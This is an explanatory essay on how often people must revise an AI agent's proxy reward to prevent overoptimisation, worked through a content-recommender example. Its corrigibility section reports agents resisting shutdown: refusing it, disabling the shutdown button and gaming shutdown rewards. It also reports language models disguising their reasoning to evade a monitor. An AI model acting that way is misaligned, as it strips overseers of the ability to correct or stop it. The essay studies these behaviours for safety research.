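# How often and how well humans must revise an AI agent's reward to keep it safe

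## Why a fixed proxy fails, and what revising it asks of people

An AI agent acts on the world to pursue a goal. In many designs, the goal is to make a number, the reward, as large as possible. People choose the reward, and they want the agent to bring about a good state of the world. A state's true utility is how good it is, counting everything people care about. Nobody knows how to write true utility down, so people give the agent a proxy, a reward that covers only some of what they care about. For example, a video site that wants informed and contented viewers may reward its ranking system for minutes watched, because minutes are easy to count.

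A proxy like this often works for a while, but if the agent keeps optimising it, further gains on the proxy can start to reduce true utility. Researchers call this overoptimisation. One remedy is iterative reward revision, in which people repeatedly correct or replace the proxy while the agent works or trains.

The most familiar case is chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's judgments of which of two answers is better, train a reward model on those judgments, and then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. The reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single score, and the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer one to the other. Lambert (2025) calls this signal "at best a proxy objective" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers track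 how far training has moved the chatbot using the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Most also subtract a penalty for this divergence from the reward to keep the chatbot near its starting point.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised model scores well even on new examples, but the score doesn't quite measure what people wanted, so testing the chatbot on fresh prompts with the same reward model won't expose the problem.

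### A world with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation formally with a human and a robot, which stand for any designer and any AI agent. The state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, and true utility increases with each one when the others are held fixed. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, where C is a cost function that rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

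The human can change the world only through the robot and can include only J of the L attributes in the proxy, where J is smaller than L, leaving the rest as unmentioned attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the robot moves the world through feasible states and, given unlimited time, raises the proxy as high as possible. The human knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

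Their illustration is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. The sum of the attributes' squares may not exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Because of the squares, raising an attribute that is already high adds more to this sum than raising a low one by the same amount.

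Now suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the feed starts at (1, 5, 5, 7), which is worth 18. The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. Reaching it requires more ad revenue (A) and a little less well-being, so an agent told only to raise A starts in the right direction. The table shows this agent's progress, assuming it lowers the other three attributes in proportion to their size.

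| A | B | C | D | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 4.35 | 6.09 | 19.8 |
| 8 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 4.22 | 18.3 |
| 9 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 3.07 | 16.4 |
| 9.9 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Nearly all the available benefit arrives by the time A reaches 5. The last tenth of a point of ad revenue lowers utility by more than two points. Proxies with more attributes do better, but still leave utility below its starting value of 18. An agent that maximises the sum of two attributes ends at 14.1, and one that maximises the sum of three ends at 17.3. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, true utility also rose, levelled off and then fell for every pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

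### Where the optimisation ends

The zeros in the last row follow from a general result. In Theorem 1, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy names. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

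That alone need not be a disaster, since an attribute at its floor may be one that people hardly miss. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. For every level of utility u, the states that are worth at least u and that the cost function allows, ignoring the floors, must form a compact set. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. When this condition holds, fully optimising any fixed proxy that leaves something out takes true utility down to any chosen level, however low, or below it, provided at least one unmentioned attribute has a deep enough floor. When the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this outcome.

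The proof uses compactness to show that, among the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still raise the proxy by giving up a little more of the unmentioned attribute. Higher proxy scores therefore exist outside this set of states, and a robot that gets close enough to the top of the proxy has to leave the set.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, illustrates this with a two-attribute example. Let true utility be happiness plus beauty, x + y, and let a state be feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The world starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, and the agent maximises x alone. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the agent ends near (4.25, 0), where true utility is 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the agent lowers it that far to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and true utility drops to about −5.7. Happiness can never pass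 4.32, so each further unit of beauty the agent sacrifices gains less happiness than the last. Neth also gives a case in which compactness fails and the agent does no harm. If feasibility requires only that x + y is at most 5, and true utility is x + 2y, an agent that maximises y can keep trading one unit of x for one unit of y forever, and each trade raises true utility.

The difference between these cases is diminishing returns, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe using sensitivity, the change in true utility when one unit of resources moves into an attribute. It equals ∂U/∂sᵢ divided by ∂C/∂sᵢ. If every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, compactness follows, given some technical conditions. In the recommender, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start that is 1/2 for ad revenue and 1/14 for well-being, so moving resources from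 well-being into ad revenue raises true utility. By the time A is 9, a unit of resources adds about three times as much true utility in well-being as in ad revenue, but the agent is still moving resources into ad revenue.

I think most readers of the proof would agree that "arbitrarily costly" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because so much depends on the floors.

Neth points out that if the same two-attribute world starts at (2, 2), worth 4, the agent's final value of 4.25 is an improvement. The recommender's losses are also limited, because its floors are at 0. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can plainly fail under such functions, and Neth proposes two different conditions that these functions can meet. Theorem 1 needs none of these assumptions, so it is the more robust result. Both theorems describe the long run and don't show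 when the decline begins, which anyone deciding when to step in needs to know.

### Naming everything is not enough

A proxy can fail even if it includes every attribute people care about. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with every such attribute but weigh them against each other differently than people do. They proved that, when the feasible states are bounded, such a proxy can drive true utility down to a given level exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier is worth that little. (On the frontier, no attribute can rise unless another falls.) In the recommender, (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier and worth 10, so some proxy that rewards all four attributes leads there. Even a plain weighted sum does harm if it counts ad revenue ten times and the other three attributes once each, because the agent then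 stops at a state worth 12.8.

Cross and colleagues show that such proxies exist, but say explicitly that they have not shown them to be likely. Their result still means that people revising a proxy must not only add forgotten attributes to the list but also get the weights roughly right.

### What real feeds show

There is some evidence that proxy and purpose diverge in deployed recommender systems. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the first ten tweets from the site's engagement-based ranking with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked. Twitter's own randomised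 experiments had found that the ranking increased time on the site, so the proxy rose without a matching gain in what users said they wanted from political content.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of the same platform, by then renamed X, in autumn 2024. Users' stated values correlated positively with the values in posts from accounts they followed (average rank correlation 0.30), but negatively with the values that the ranking amplified (−0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, whose stated values correlated slightly positively with the amplified values in a replication.

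Both studies found a gap between engagement and stated preference, but neither followed a feed as optimisation intensified, so they could not show the rise and fall in the table. Stated preference is also only a proxy for true utility.

### Three questions for any scheme of revision

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model revision by letting the human step in at regular intervals of length δ. Each time, the human looks at how the world has changed, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. The human is guaranteed to gain if they use a suitable rule to choose each new proxy and the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough.

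The effect of the update interval δ, the time between revisions, depends on the agent's speed ε, the most it can change the world per unit of time. Between two revisions, the agent can move the world a distance of up to εδ. If the recommender can take A from 1 to 5 in that time, people return to a feed worth 19.8 and can stop there. If it can take A to 9, they return to one worth 16.4.

People can miss a fall in true utility when they don't see every attribute. For example, a dashboard might show ad revenue, engagement quality and diversity but not well-being. The three visible attributes add up to 11 at the start and 13.4 when A is 9, so the dashboard shows a gain even though true utility has fallen by about 1.6. Checking the same dashboard more often would not reveal this loss.

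People's feedback may be inaccurate even if they see all four attributes. If they count ad revenue at three times its real worth, their estimate of utility keeps rising until A is about 8.7, so they approve every step up to that point. By then, true utility is 17.1, below where it started.

How often and how well people must revise the reward also depends on what revision is meant to achieve. A guarantee of improvement means that people end up better off whichever path the agent takes. A bound on loss is weaker. It means that true utility never falls more than a stated amount below its starting level, though people may well end up worse off. In the supplement to their paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise separate results that hold for every path from lower limits set by the worst path. A good average result still allows individual runs to go very badly.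 Suppose a scheme gains one point in nine runs out of ten and loses eight in the tenth. Its average gain is 0.1 points per run and its loss never exceeds eight, but it does not guarantee improvement.

A bound is also less useful the looser it is. A recommender that always uses its full budget cannot reduce true utility below 10, so the loss from the starting state is at most 8 even if nobody revises its reward.

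## A schedule for an agent of known speed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a game between the human and the agent to work out how people who revise the reward could do better than just capping their losses. The game gives an upper limit on the time between updates, provided the human knows how fast the agent can change the world and which attributes most deserve resources at the moment.

### The rules of the game

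Each round of the game lasts one update interval, δ, and has three steps.

1. The human looks at every state the world has passed through since the start. They then keep the current proxy, replace it or switch the agent off.
2. The agent chooses a path. If the proxy is new, the agent picks a path through feasible states that raises the proxy and would, given unlimited time, raise it as high as possible. If the proxy is the old one, the agent carries on along its existing path. If the human has switched the agent off, the world stays as it is.
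3. The agent follows its path for a time δ, and then the human returns.

A human who keeps the same proxy at every visit faces the same losses as in the fixed-proxy model, but can now stop the agent before they occur. This raises the question of how much good the agent can do before then.

In most respects these rules favour the human, who sees all L attributes without error, loses nothing by visiting and can stop the world from changing by switching the agent off. But the human cannot act between visits or predict which path the agent will take.

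### Why the agent must not waste anything

Under these rules alone, the human cannot count on any gain. By Proposition 3, the strategy with the best worst case is to switch the agent off immediately, for a gain of zero.

The proof uses an agent that raises one named attribute at a tiny rate h while cutting an unmentioned attribute at the enormous rate 1/h. The agent is following the rules because the proxy goes up. However short the interval, some h is small enough for the loss to outweigh the gain. In the recommender, this agent would destroy content diversity while earning almost no extra ad revenue.

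The agent in this proof has no speed limit. Adding one would cap the loss between two visits, but the human still couldn't be sure of a gain, because even a slow agent could start reducing diversity immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient. A move from s⁽⁰⁾ to s is efficient if no other feasible state scores at least as high on the proxy while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting value and at least one strictly closer. For example, suppose the feed starts at (1, 5, 5, 7) and the agent is told to raise ad revenue. Moving to (2, 4, 5, 7) is inefficient because (2, 4.69, 5, 7) is also feasible, gives the same ad revenue and lowers engagement quality less.

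*Avoiding the Midas Touch* describes the assumption informally by saying that the agent "will not purposelessly decrease" unmentioned attributes. The agent may still decrease them when that increases its reward. For example, an efficient recommender can cut whichever attribute people would least like to lose, as long as it uses all the resources this frees to increase ad revenue.

This is a substantial assumption. An agent that has used up its users' attention has some reason to be efficient, because any attention it wastes could have earned revenue. An agent with attention to spare has no such reason, and might lower well-being as a by-product without gaining anything.

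### Which attributes to name

When the agent is efficient, the human can choose a proxy by comparing the attributes' sensitivities, (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), to find the attribute for which one more unit of resources would add the most true utility.

In Theorem 3, the human names the J attributes with the largest sensitivities at the current state. The proxy is true utility with every unnamed attribute held at its current value. For the recommender with only A named, the proxy is A + 17. If every named attribute has a strictly larger sensitivity than every unnamed one, then within some region around the current state, any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility.

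The proof uses a number α that lies between the sensitivities of the named attributes and those of the unmentioned ones. Sensitivities change smoothly, so near the current state the named ones all stay above α + m and the unmentioned ones all stay below α − m, for some margin m. An efficient agent moves every unit of resources it takes from an unmentioned attribute to a named one. For each unit moved, people lose at most α − m from the unmentioned attribute and gain at least α + m from the named one, for a net gain of at least 2m.

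That calculation treats U and C as linear. Their curvature introduces an error that grows with the square of the distance moved, while the gain grows in proportion to the distance. The gain therefore exceeds the error if the distance is short enough, but may not if it is long.

In the recommender, an agent that moves resources from engagement quality (B) into ad revenue (A) at first loses about 0.2 points of B for each point of A it gains, so true utility rises by about 0.8 points. This gain per point of A shrinks as A grows.

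Proposition 4 turns this into a schedule. The safe distance is how far the world can move from its present state while gains on the current proxy still guarantee a gain in true utility. As long as εδ, the furthest the agent can move the world between visits, stays within the safe distance, the human comes back to a better world than they left. They can then work out the sensitivities again, name a new set of attributes and repeat. Halving the interval has the same effect on the guarantee as halving the agent's speed.

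### Fifty-seven hours or thirty-four minutes

Theorem 3 shows that a safe distance exists but doesn't give its length. The recommender is simple enough that the distance can be calculated. The illustrative calculation below uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's utility function and resource limit, but the starting feed, speeds and times are not theirs.

Suppose the human can name only one attribute. At (1, 5, 5, 7), ad revenue (A) is the most sensitive, so the human names it. The agent can take resources from any of the other three. Taking them from well-being would be best for people, because it is the highest of the three and a small cut there frees the most resources. The worst an efficient agent can do is take everything from one of the attributes at 5, say B.

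Diversity and well-being then stay at 5 and 7. The squares of the four attributes must still add up to 100, so A² + B² = 26, and true utility is A + B + 12. It peaks at 19.2, when A and B are both √13, or about 3.6. It then falls, returning to 18 when A = 5 and B = 1, because A and B have swapped values and their sum is the same as before.

Each attribute changes by 4 between (1, 5) and (5, 1), so the straight-line distance is √(4² + 4²) = 4√2 ≈ 5.66. In general, the safe distance is √2 times the gap between A and the next smallest attribute.

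It remains to check that the agent can't do harm sooner by spreading its cuts. Suppose the world has moved a distance r and true utility is no higher than at the start. Let x be the rise in A, and let y be the total fall in the other three attributes, so that y is at least x. Two facts about r then settle the matter:

- The old and new states both have squares that add up to 100. It follows that r² is twice the sum of each fall multiplied by that attribute's starting value, minus 2x. Every starting value is at least 5, so r² is at least 10y − 2x, and therefore at least 8y.
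- r² is also x² plus the squares of the individual falls, which is at most 2y². So y is at least r/√2.

Together these give r² ≥ 8r/√2, so r is at least 5.66. No mixture of cuts brings true utility back to 18 over a shorter distance.

An agent that moves 0.1 units an hour needs about 57 hours to cover 5.66 units, and one that moves 10 units an hour needs 34 minutes. These estimates err slightly on the safe side, because the agent has to travel 6 units along the curve A² + B² = 26.

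These times are also deadlines, and a sensible human would return well before them. Someone who returns to the slow agent just before its deadline may find that true utility has already risen and then lost the whole gain. In the worst case, the best time to return is when true utility peaks, after about 30 hours for the slow agent or 18 minutes for the fast one.

The deadline also shortens as the agent succeeds. The table shows how long the human can stay away if they name A again at each point on the worst-case path. The last column gives A's sensitivity divided by B's.

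| A | B | True utility | Safe distance | Time at 0.1 units an hour | Time at 10 units an hour | Sensitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 18 | 5.66 | 57 hours | 34 minutes | 5 |
| 2 | 4.69 | 18.69 | 3.80 | 38 hours | 23 minutes | 2.3 |
| 3 | 4.12 | 19.12 | 1.59 | 16 hours | 10 minutes | 1.4 |
| 3.5 | 3.71 | 19.21 | 0.29 | 3 hours | 2 minutes | 1.06 |
| 3.6 | 3.61 | 19.21 | 0.016 | 9 minutes | 6 seconds | 1.003 |

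When A and B are equal, the safe distance is zero and no interval between revisions is short enough. Theorem 3 no longer applies, since A is not strictly more sensitive than B. The human has to switch the agent off to be sure of keeping what they have gained.

Very little value is left to gain by then. Suppose the human can visit the slow agent only once a day. After the first day, the worst-case feed is about (3.16, 4.00, 5, 7), worth 19.16. The safe distance is now 1.19, which the agent can cover in 12 hours, so the human must stop there, having gained 1.16 of a possible 1.21 points. Someone who visited every hour could collect most of the remaining 0.05, but that would hardly justify the extra visits.

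### What naming more attributes buys

The guarantee ends at 19.2, short of the best feasible value of 20, because the human can name only one attribute. If they could name two, they could continue from (3.6, 3.6, 5, 7) by naming A and B together and letting the agent take resources from diversity. With frequent enough revisions, this works until A, B and C are all about 4.1, where true utility is 19.4. If they could name three, they could go on to move resources out of well-being until all four attributes were at 5. This fits the general result, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee lasts until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. (They also show that the human can reach the best state with only two named attributes if the agent leaves all the others untouched, which is a much stronger demand on the agent.)

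Pursuing even one attribute at a time compares well with a fixed proxy if the schedule is well timed. An agent that pursues only ad revenue on such a schedule ends at 19.2 or better, compared with 17.3 for an agent that maximises the sum of three attributes without any revision.

The human does best to start by naming A alone and add other attributes as they become equally sensitive. Naming A, B and C at (1, 5, 5, 7) would halve the time the human can stay away, because the agent could ignore ad revenue and move resources from well-being into engagement quality. Utility would be back at 18 when those two had swapped values, at (1, 7, 5, 5), after the agent had moved only 2.83 units. Naming just A and B would be worse still, because B and C are equally sensitive and the agent could lower true utility at once by moving resources from C to B.

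### When people name the wrong attribute

All these intervals depend on the human naming the right attribute. Suppose they name well-being (D), the least sensitive of the four. If the agent takes resources from ad revenue (A), then A² + D² = 50. At the starting values of A = 1 and D = 7, ad revenue falls about seven times as fast as well-being rises. By the time well-being has risen by 0.05, ad revenue has fallen by 0.45. The slow agent reduces ad revenue to zero in about ten hours, when well-being has reached only 7.07.

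The agent's other options are harmful too. It gives up about 1.4 units of engagement quality or diversity for each unit of well-being it gains, so true utility falls from the start whichever one it draws on, and the safe distance is zero. If the human visits every hour and names well-being each time, the agent can do as much damage in ten hours as it would unsupervised. Frequent visits help only if they lead the human to notice that utility is falling and change their mind.

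With other mistakes, the result depends on where the agent takes resources from. If the human names engagement quality, the agent might take them from well-being and lose about 0.7 units for each unit gained, which is an improvement, or it might just as well take them from ad revenue and lose about five.

At the start, ad revenue is five times as sensitive as the next attribute, so the human could underrate it almost fivefold and still name it as the most sensitive. That margin shrinks along with the safe distance, as the last column of the table shows. When A reaches 3.5, underrating ad revenue by 6% is enough to make the human name the wrong attribute. The human therefore has to both visit more often and judge more accurately.

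Overrating an attribute causes harm later. People who value ad revenue at three times its real worth are right to name it at first, but they keep naming it long after they should have stopped. Extra visits don't help, because these people name ad revenue again at each one.

### How much the human has to know

Sensitivity is a ratio of derivatives of U and C, so computing it exactly requires both functions. But a human who had U in full could give it to the agent instead of a proxy, so on this view Theorem 3 assumes away the problem it is meant to solve.

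The best reply is that choosing a proxy requires knowing much less than the whole of U. When the human names a single attribute, any reward that rises with that attribute sends the agent in the same direction, so the human needs to know only which attribute matters most at the moment. Hadfield-Menell makes a similar point in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*. He says that with fast enough updates, a proxy can supply "local directions of improvement" and doesn't have to define what people want in the long run. For example, many people can say that they need more sleep this week even though they could never write down a formula for a good life.

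Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people can report what matters to them. They asked Americans to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then to report how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those inferred from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. For each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, which matter most for choosing a proxy, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. Some people were almost perfectly accurate and others did worse than chance.

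Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, found weaker self-knowledge when people chose between hypothetical high schools. Across four studies, the average correlation between stated and inferred weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. In the first study it was 0.52, compared with 0.79 for simulated choosers who knew their own weights perfectly. Stated and inferred weights predicted different choices in 16% to 21% of decisions.

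The two sets of correlations are not directly comparable. Morris and colleagues correlated the nine weights within each person, which roughly tests whether people can rank their own priorities. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether people who said they gave it more weight than other people did actually gave it more. The results of Morris and colleagues are therefore more relevant to the game, and they suggest that many people could name the right attribute while its lead is large. Neither study is evidence that people have the precision needed for the bottom rows of the table.

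The participants were also given a list of attributes, while people who oversee a real system may have to discover what belongs on the list. In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of clickbait. Platforms rewarded clicks, and misleading headlines spread in response. Designers learned of the problem from user reports and surveys, and they had to invent the concept of clickbait before they could measure it and change the reward, for example by tracking how quickly readers came back after following a news link. In a case like this, the update interval includes the time it takes to notice a problem, understand it and find a way to measure it.

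To rank attributes by sensitivity, people need to know how easy each one is to raise as well as how much it matters, and they can't learn the former by introspection. In the recommender, one more point of any of the four attributes adds exactly one point of true utility, so people asked which attribute they cared about most would have to answer that all four were equal. Ad revenue comes first only because it is the easiest to raise, which depends on users' attention and the site's screen space.

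People could learn about the tradeoffs by watching, because the rules let them see the whole history. After an hour with the slow agent, they would see that ad revenue had risen by about 0.10 and engagement quality had fallen by about 0.02, so each point of revenue gained currently lowers quality by about a fifth of a point. Trying the wrong attribute for an hour would lower their utility by less than 0.1 points. With the fast agent, they would have to end the same trial after 36 seconds to keep the loss that small.

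Even with a perfect ranking, the human couldn't work out how long they could stay away. The 57-hour figure came from a formula for the safe distance, and deriving that formula required both U and C. Someone with only a ranking knows that some interval is short enough, but not whether it is a week or a minute. I think this is the most serious gap in the reply, because people who set a schedule need a number. They can start with very short intervals and lengthen them cautiously, but judging by the table, an interval that was safe once may be too long the next time.

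### Small steps, and whether they are necessary

Mathematicians may find this result familiar. A person who walks on a smooth hill in an upward-sloping direction will get higher if their steps are small enough. Theorem 3 is much the same result for true utility, and Proposition 4 adds the condition that the steps must be small.

The mathematics can fairly be described as hill climbing, except that the human doesn't choose the direction. The human names some attributes, and the agent decides where to find the resources. The theorem shows that if the human names the most sensitive attributes, every efficient choice by the agent is a step uphill, including the one people would like least. The game also makes explicit that the agent's speed multiplied by the interval between revisions is what matters, so a monthly review may be adequate for one system but too infrequent for another that is a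 thousand times faster.

The result shows that continued revision of the reward is sufficient under certain assumptions, but not that it is necessary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claim only that some interactivity is desirable. In the recommender, a limit on movement would do nearly as well. An agent told to raise ad revenue and built to stop after moving 3 units would reach about 19.2 in the worst case without any visits, though its designers would need to know that 3 was the right limit.

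*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result in a different model, that an agent with a flawed objective can still leave people better off if its capabilities are limited to the right degree. The paper leaves for future work the question of under what conditions continual updating can avert catastrophe.

### An agent that accepts revision

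Everything so far assumes that the agent lets the human revise its proxy. In the game, the agent adopts any new proxy at once and stops when the human tells it to. It also plans each path as if the current proxy would last forever, so it never prepares for the next visit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their solution depends on the agent not hindering the human from adjusting the proxy.

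An agent that did anticipate revision would have a reason to prevent it. Suppose ad revenue has reached 3.6 and the human is about to switch the agent off. By the agent's current proxy, this is a bad outcome because ad revenue could still rise to 10. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) argues that almost any goal creates this incentive, because an agent is less likely to achieve a goal if it stops pursuing it. Researchers call a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes that people request through designated channels.

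Simple fixes tend to replace one problem with another. Hudson illustrates this with an agent on a grid that has to reach a target. On the way it crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. Without a fix, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it first detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes back over the tile to trigger more requests.

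In Hudson's proposal, the designers first let the agent refuse any request without penalty, so that it gains nothing by making a detour to the button. They then score each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had refused, and add a small bonus for accepting. Walking straight to the target still scores better than pressing the button, and accepting now scores better than refusing, so the agent heads for the target and shuts down if asked.

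Hudson proves that this construction yields a corrigible goal for any original goal that doesn't value its own preservation, with no loss of performance before a request arrives. The method worked in grid experiments. In language models, a version that changed only the prompt sharply reduced how often the models disguised their written reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. But the agent still has no reason to avoid blocking requests when blocking leaves it no worse off, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that interfering with the channel always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

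Tests of current systems cover only part of what the game assumes. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether seven models comply with shutdown requests that arrive while they are working on software tasks. It doesn't test whether they would try to prevent those requests, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would count as fully compliant. The tests also cover only goals given in the models' instructions, and an agent might more stubbornly defend a goal it had acquired in training.

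## Two variants: holding everything else still, and stopping when things get worse

An efficient agent does harm if people wait too long to revise its reward, and they probably don't know enough about true utility to calculate how long they can wait. Two other schemes avoid that calculation. Designers can build an agent that leaves everything its proxy doesn't include unchanged, or people can monitor the results and stop the agent when things get worse.

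### An agent that leaves the rest alone

Suppose every unmentioned attribute keeps its starting value while the agent works. As before, the human builds the proxy by taking true utility and fixing the unmentioned attributes at those values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in Proposition 2 that overoptimisation then disappears. Because the unmentioned attributes don't change, the proxy equals true utility in every state the agent can reach, so any gain in one is an equal gain in the other.

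This removes the deadline. Suppose the recommender starts at (1, 5, 5, 7) and the human names ad revenue (A) and well-being (D). The squares of these two must add up to 50, and their sum is largest when both are 5. The agent therefore takes the feed to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best feasible state, and stays there, because any further change would lower the proxy. The path is about 4.6 units long, which takes just under two days at 0.1 units an hour and 27 minutes at 10 units an hour. A human who comes back a month later still finds a feed worth 20, and has lost only the time in which they could have given the agent something else to do.

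The human has to name at least two attributes here. An agent that may change only ad revenue can do nothing, because the feed already uses its whole budget and the agent can't take resources from anywhere else.

Proposition 2 also assumes that the proxy weights the named attributes correctly relative to each other, but the example tolerates large errors in those weights. If people count ad revenue at three times its real worth, the agent stops at about (6.7, 5, 5, 2.2), worth 18.9. They would have to overrate it more than sevenfold to end up below 18. When the agent could draw on all the other attributes, the same error led people to approve a fall to 17.1.

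Proposition 5 generalizes this into a procedure. At each visit, the human names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility then converges to its best feasible value if U is concave and C is convex. These conditions roughly mean that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and is harder to achieve.

The proof first shows that true utility settles, because it never falls under this scheme and can't rise without limit. It can't settle while resources are unused or while two attributes differ in sensitivity, since naming those two would raise it again. So when it settles, all attributes have the same sensitivity, α, and the budget is fully spent. By concavity and convexity, moving from there to any other state changes true utility by at most α times the change in cost. Cost can't rise because the budget is spent,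 so no feasible state is better.

The recommender needed only one round because B and C were already at 5. If the feed starts at (1, 3, 4, 8.6), worth 16.6, the recipe takes five rounds, although the feed is worth 19.2 after the first round and 19.99 after the third.

### The price of holding still

The agent has to detect and hold constant attributes that nobody has listed. For example, a recommender that trades well-being for ad revenue must leave content diversity unchanged, even if nobody mentioned diversity to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. They note that early research instead tried to restrict changes to the overall state of the world, and they expect a robust version to remain difficult.

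The recipe is also hard for the human to follow, because they must find the least sensitive attribute and put it in the proxy. In the recommender this is community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely challenging to measure. People could instead put the other three attributes in the proxy and still reach 19.4, but only if the agent can hold well-being at 7 when they can't measure it themselves.

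A further objection is that the world also changes without the agent, and holding everything still makes sense only where the agent is the sole source of change. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, an agent that must keep every unmentioned attribute constant has to keep cutting the tree back to its original height. Likewise, if users became happier for reasons unrelated to the recommender, it would have to make them less happy again.

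One fix is to compare the world with what it would have been without the agent, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in work that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite. The agent could then let the tree grow. But it would need to predict how each attribute, including those nobody listed, would have changed without it, which is harder than remembering their starting values.

### Stopping when things get worse

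Neth objects that the recipe of naming the most and least sensitive attributes could eventually require people to name any attribute, so they must be able to measure every attribute and its sensitivity. If they could, they would hardly need a proxy. A rough ranking of attributes may be enough to choose a proxy, as the previous section argued, but it doesn't help with an attribute nobody can measure.

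In Neth's alternative, "chill optimization", people build the best proxy they can and let the agent pursue it. If true utility starts to fall, they stop the agent, try to build a better proxy and begin again. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, not how good things are or how much each attribute matters. Residents, for example, can often tell that their town is becoming a worse place to live without being able to score it. Neth finds the strategy plausible for public policy as well as for AI.

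### When a decline is bound to come

A stopping rule is worth having only if the proxy will eventually do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness argument for this requires very low floors and a utility function with no worst possible value. Neth proposes two conditions that require neither of these.

Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy drives all the unmentioned attributes to their floors, so it can't lead to a best state. It may still lead to a better state than the present one.

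Actual Balance rules that out. It holds if some attribute the proxy doesn't mention is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave people worse off than when they started. Neth's example is a university department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. The department might gain by accepting slightly less significant papers if it got many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for losing all significance.

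In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, an agent that maximises happiness ends at a state worth 4.25. If the world starts at (2, 2), worth 4, Minimal Balance holds but Actual Balance fails, and people end up better off. If it starts at (3, 3), worth 6, both conditions hold and people end up worse off. The recommender's starting feed also satisfies Actual Balance, whichever attributes the proxy omits. With any one attribute at zero, the other three can total at most 17.3, which is less than 18.

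Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. A feed that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), worth 16, fails the condition because a feed with one attribute at zero can be worth 17.3. An agent that maximises ad revenue alone would still reduce its value to 10.

Neth prefers these conditions partly because they use the floors that attributes actually have. They also require less of true utility. Compactness requires the sizes of utility differences to be meaningful, because squeezing an unbounded scale into a bounded one destroys compactness without changing how states rank. Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. These conditions therefore suit a stopping rule for people who can tell which of two states is better but not by how much.

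Actual Balance arguably comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the harm follows from the condition in one short step. But it replaces an abstract question about compact sets with one people can try to answer, namely whether anything they could get in return would make up for losing a particular thing entirely. Neither condition shows when the decline will begin.

### How soon people must notice

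In the worst case for a recommender told to raise ad revenue, true utility peaks at 19.2 after about 3.0 units of travel and falls back to 18 after about 6.0. People therefore have 30 hours after the peak to notice the decline if the agent moves 0.1 units an hour, or 18 minutes if it moves 10.

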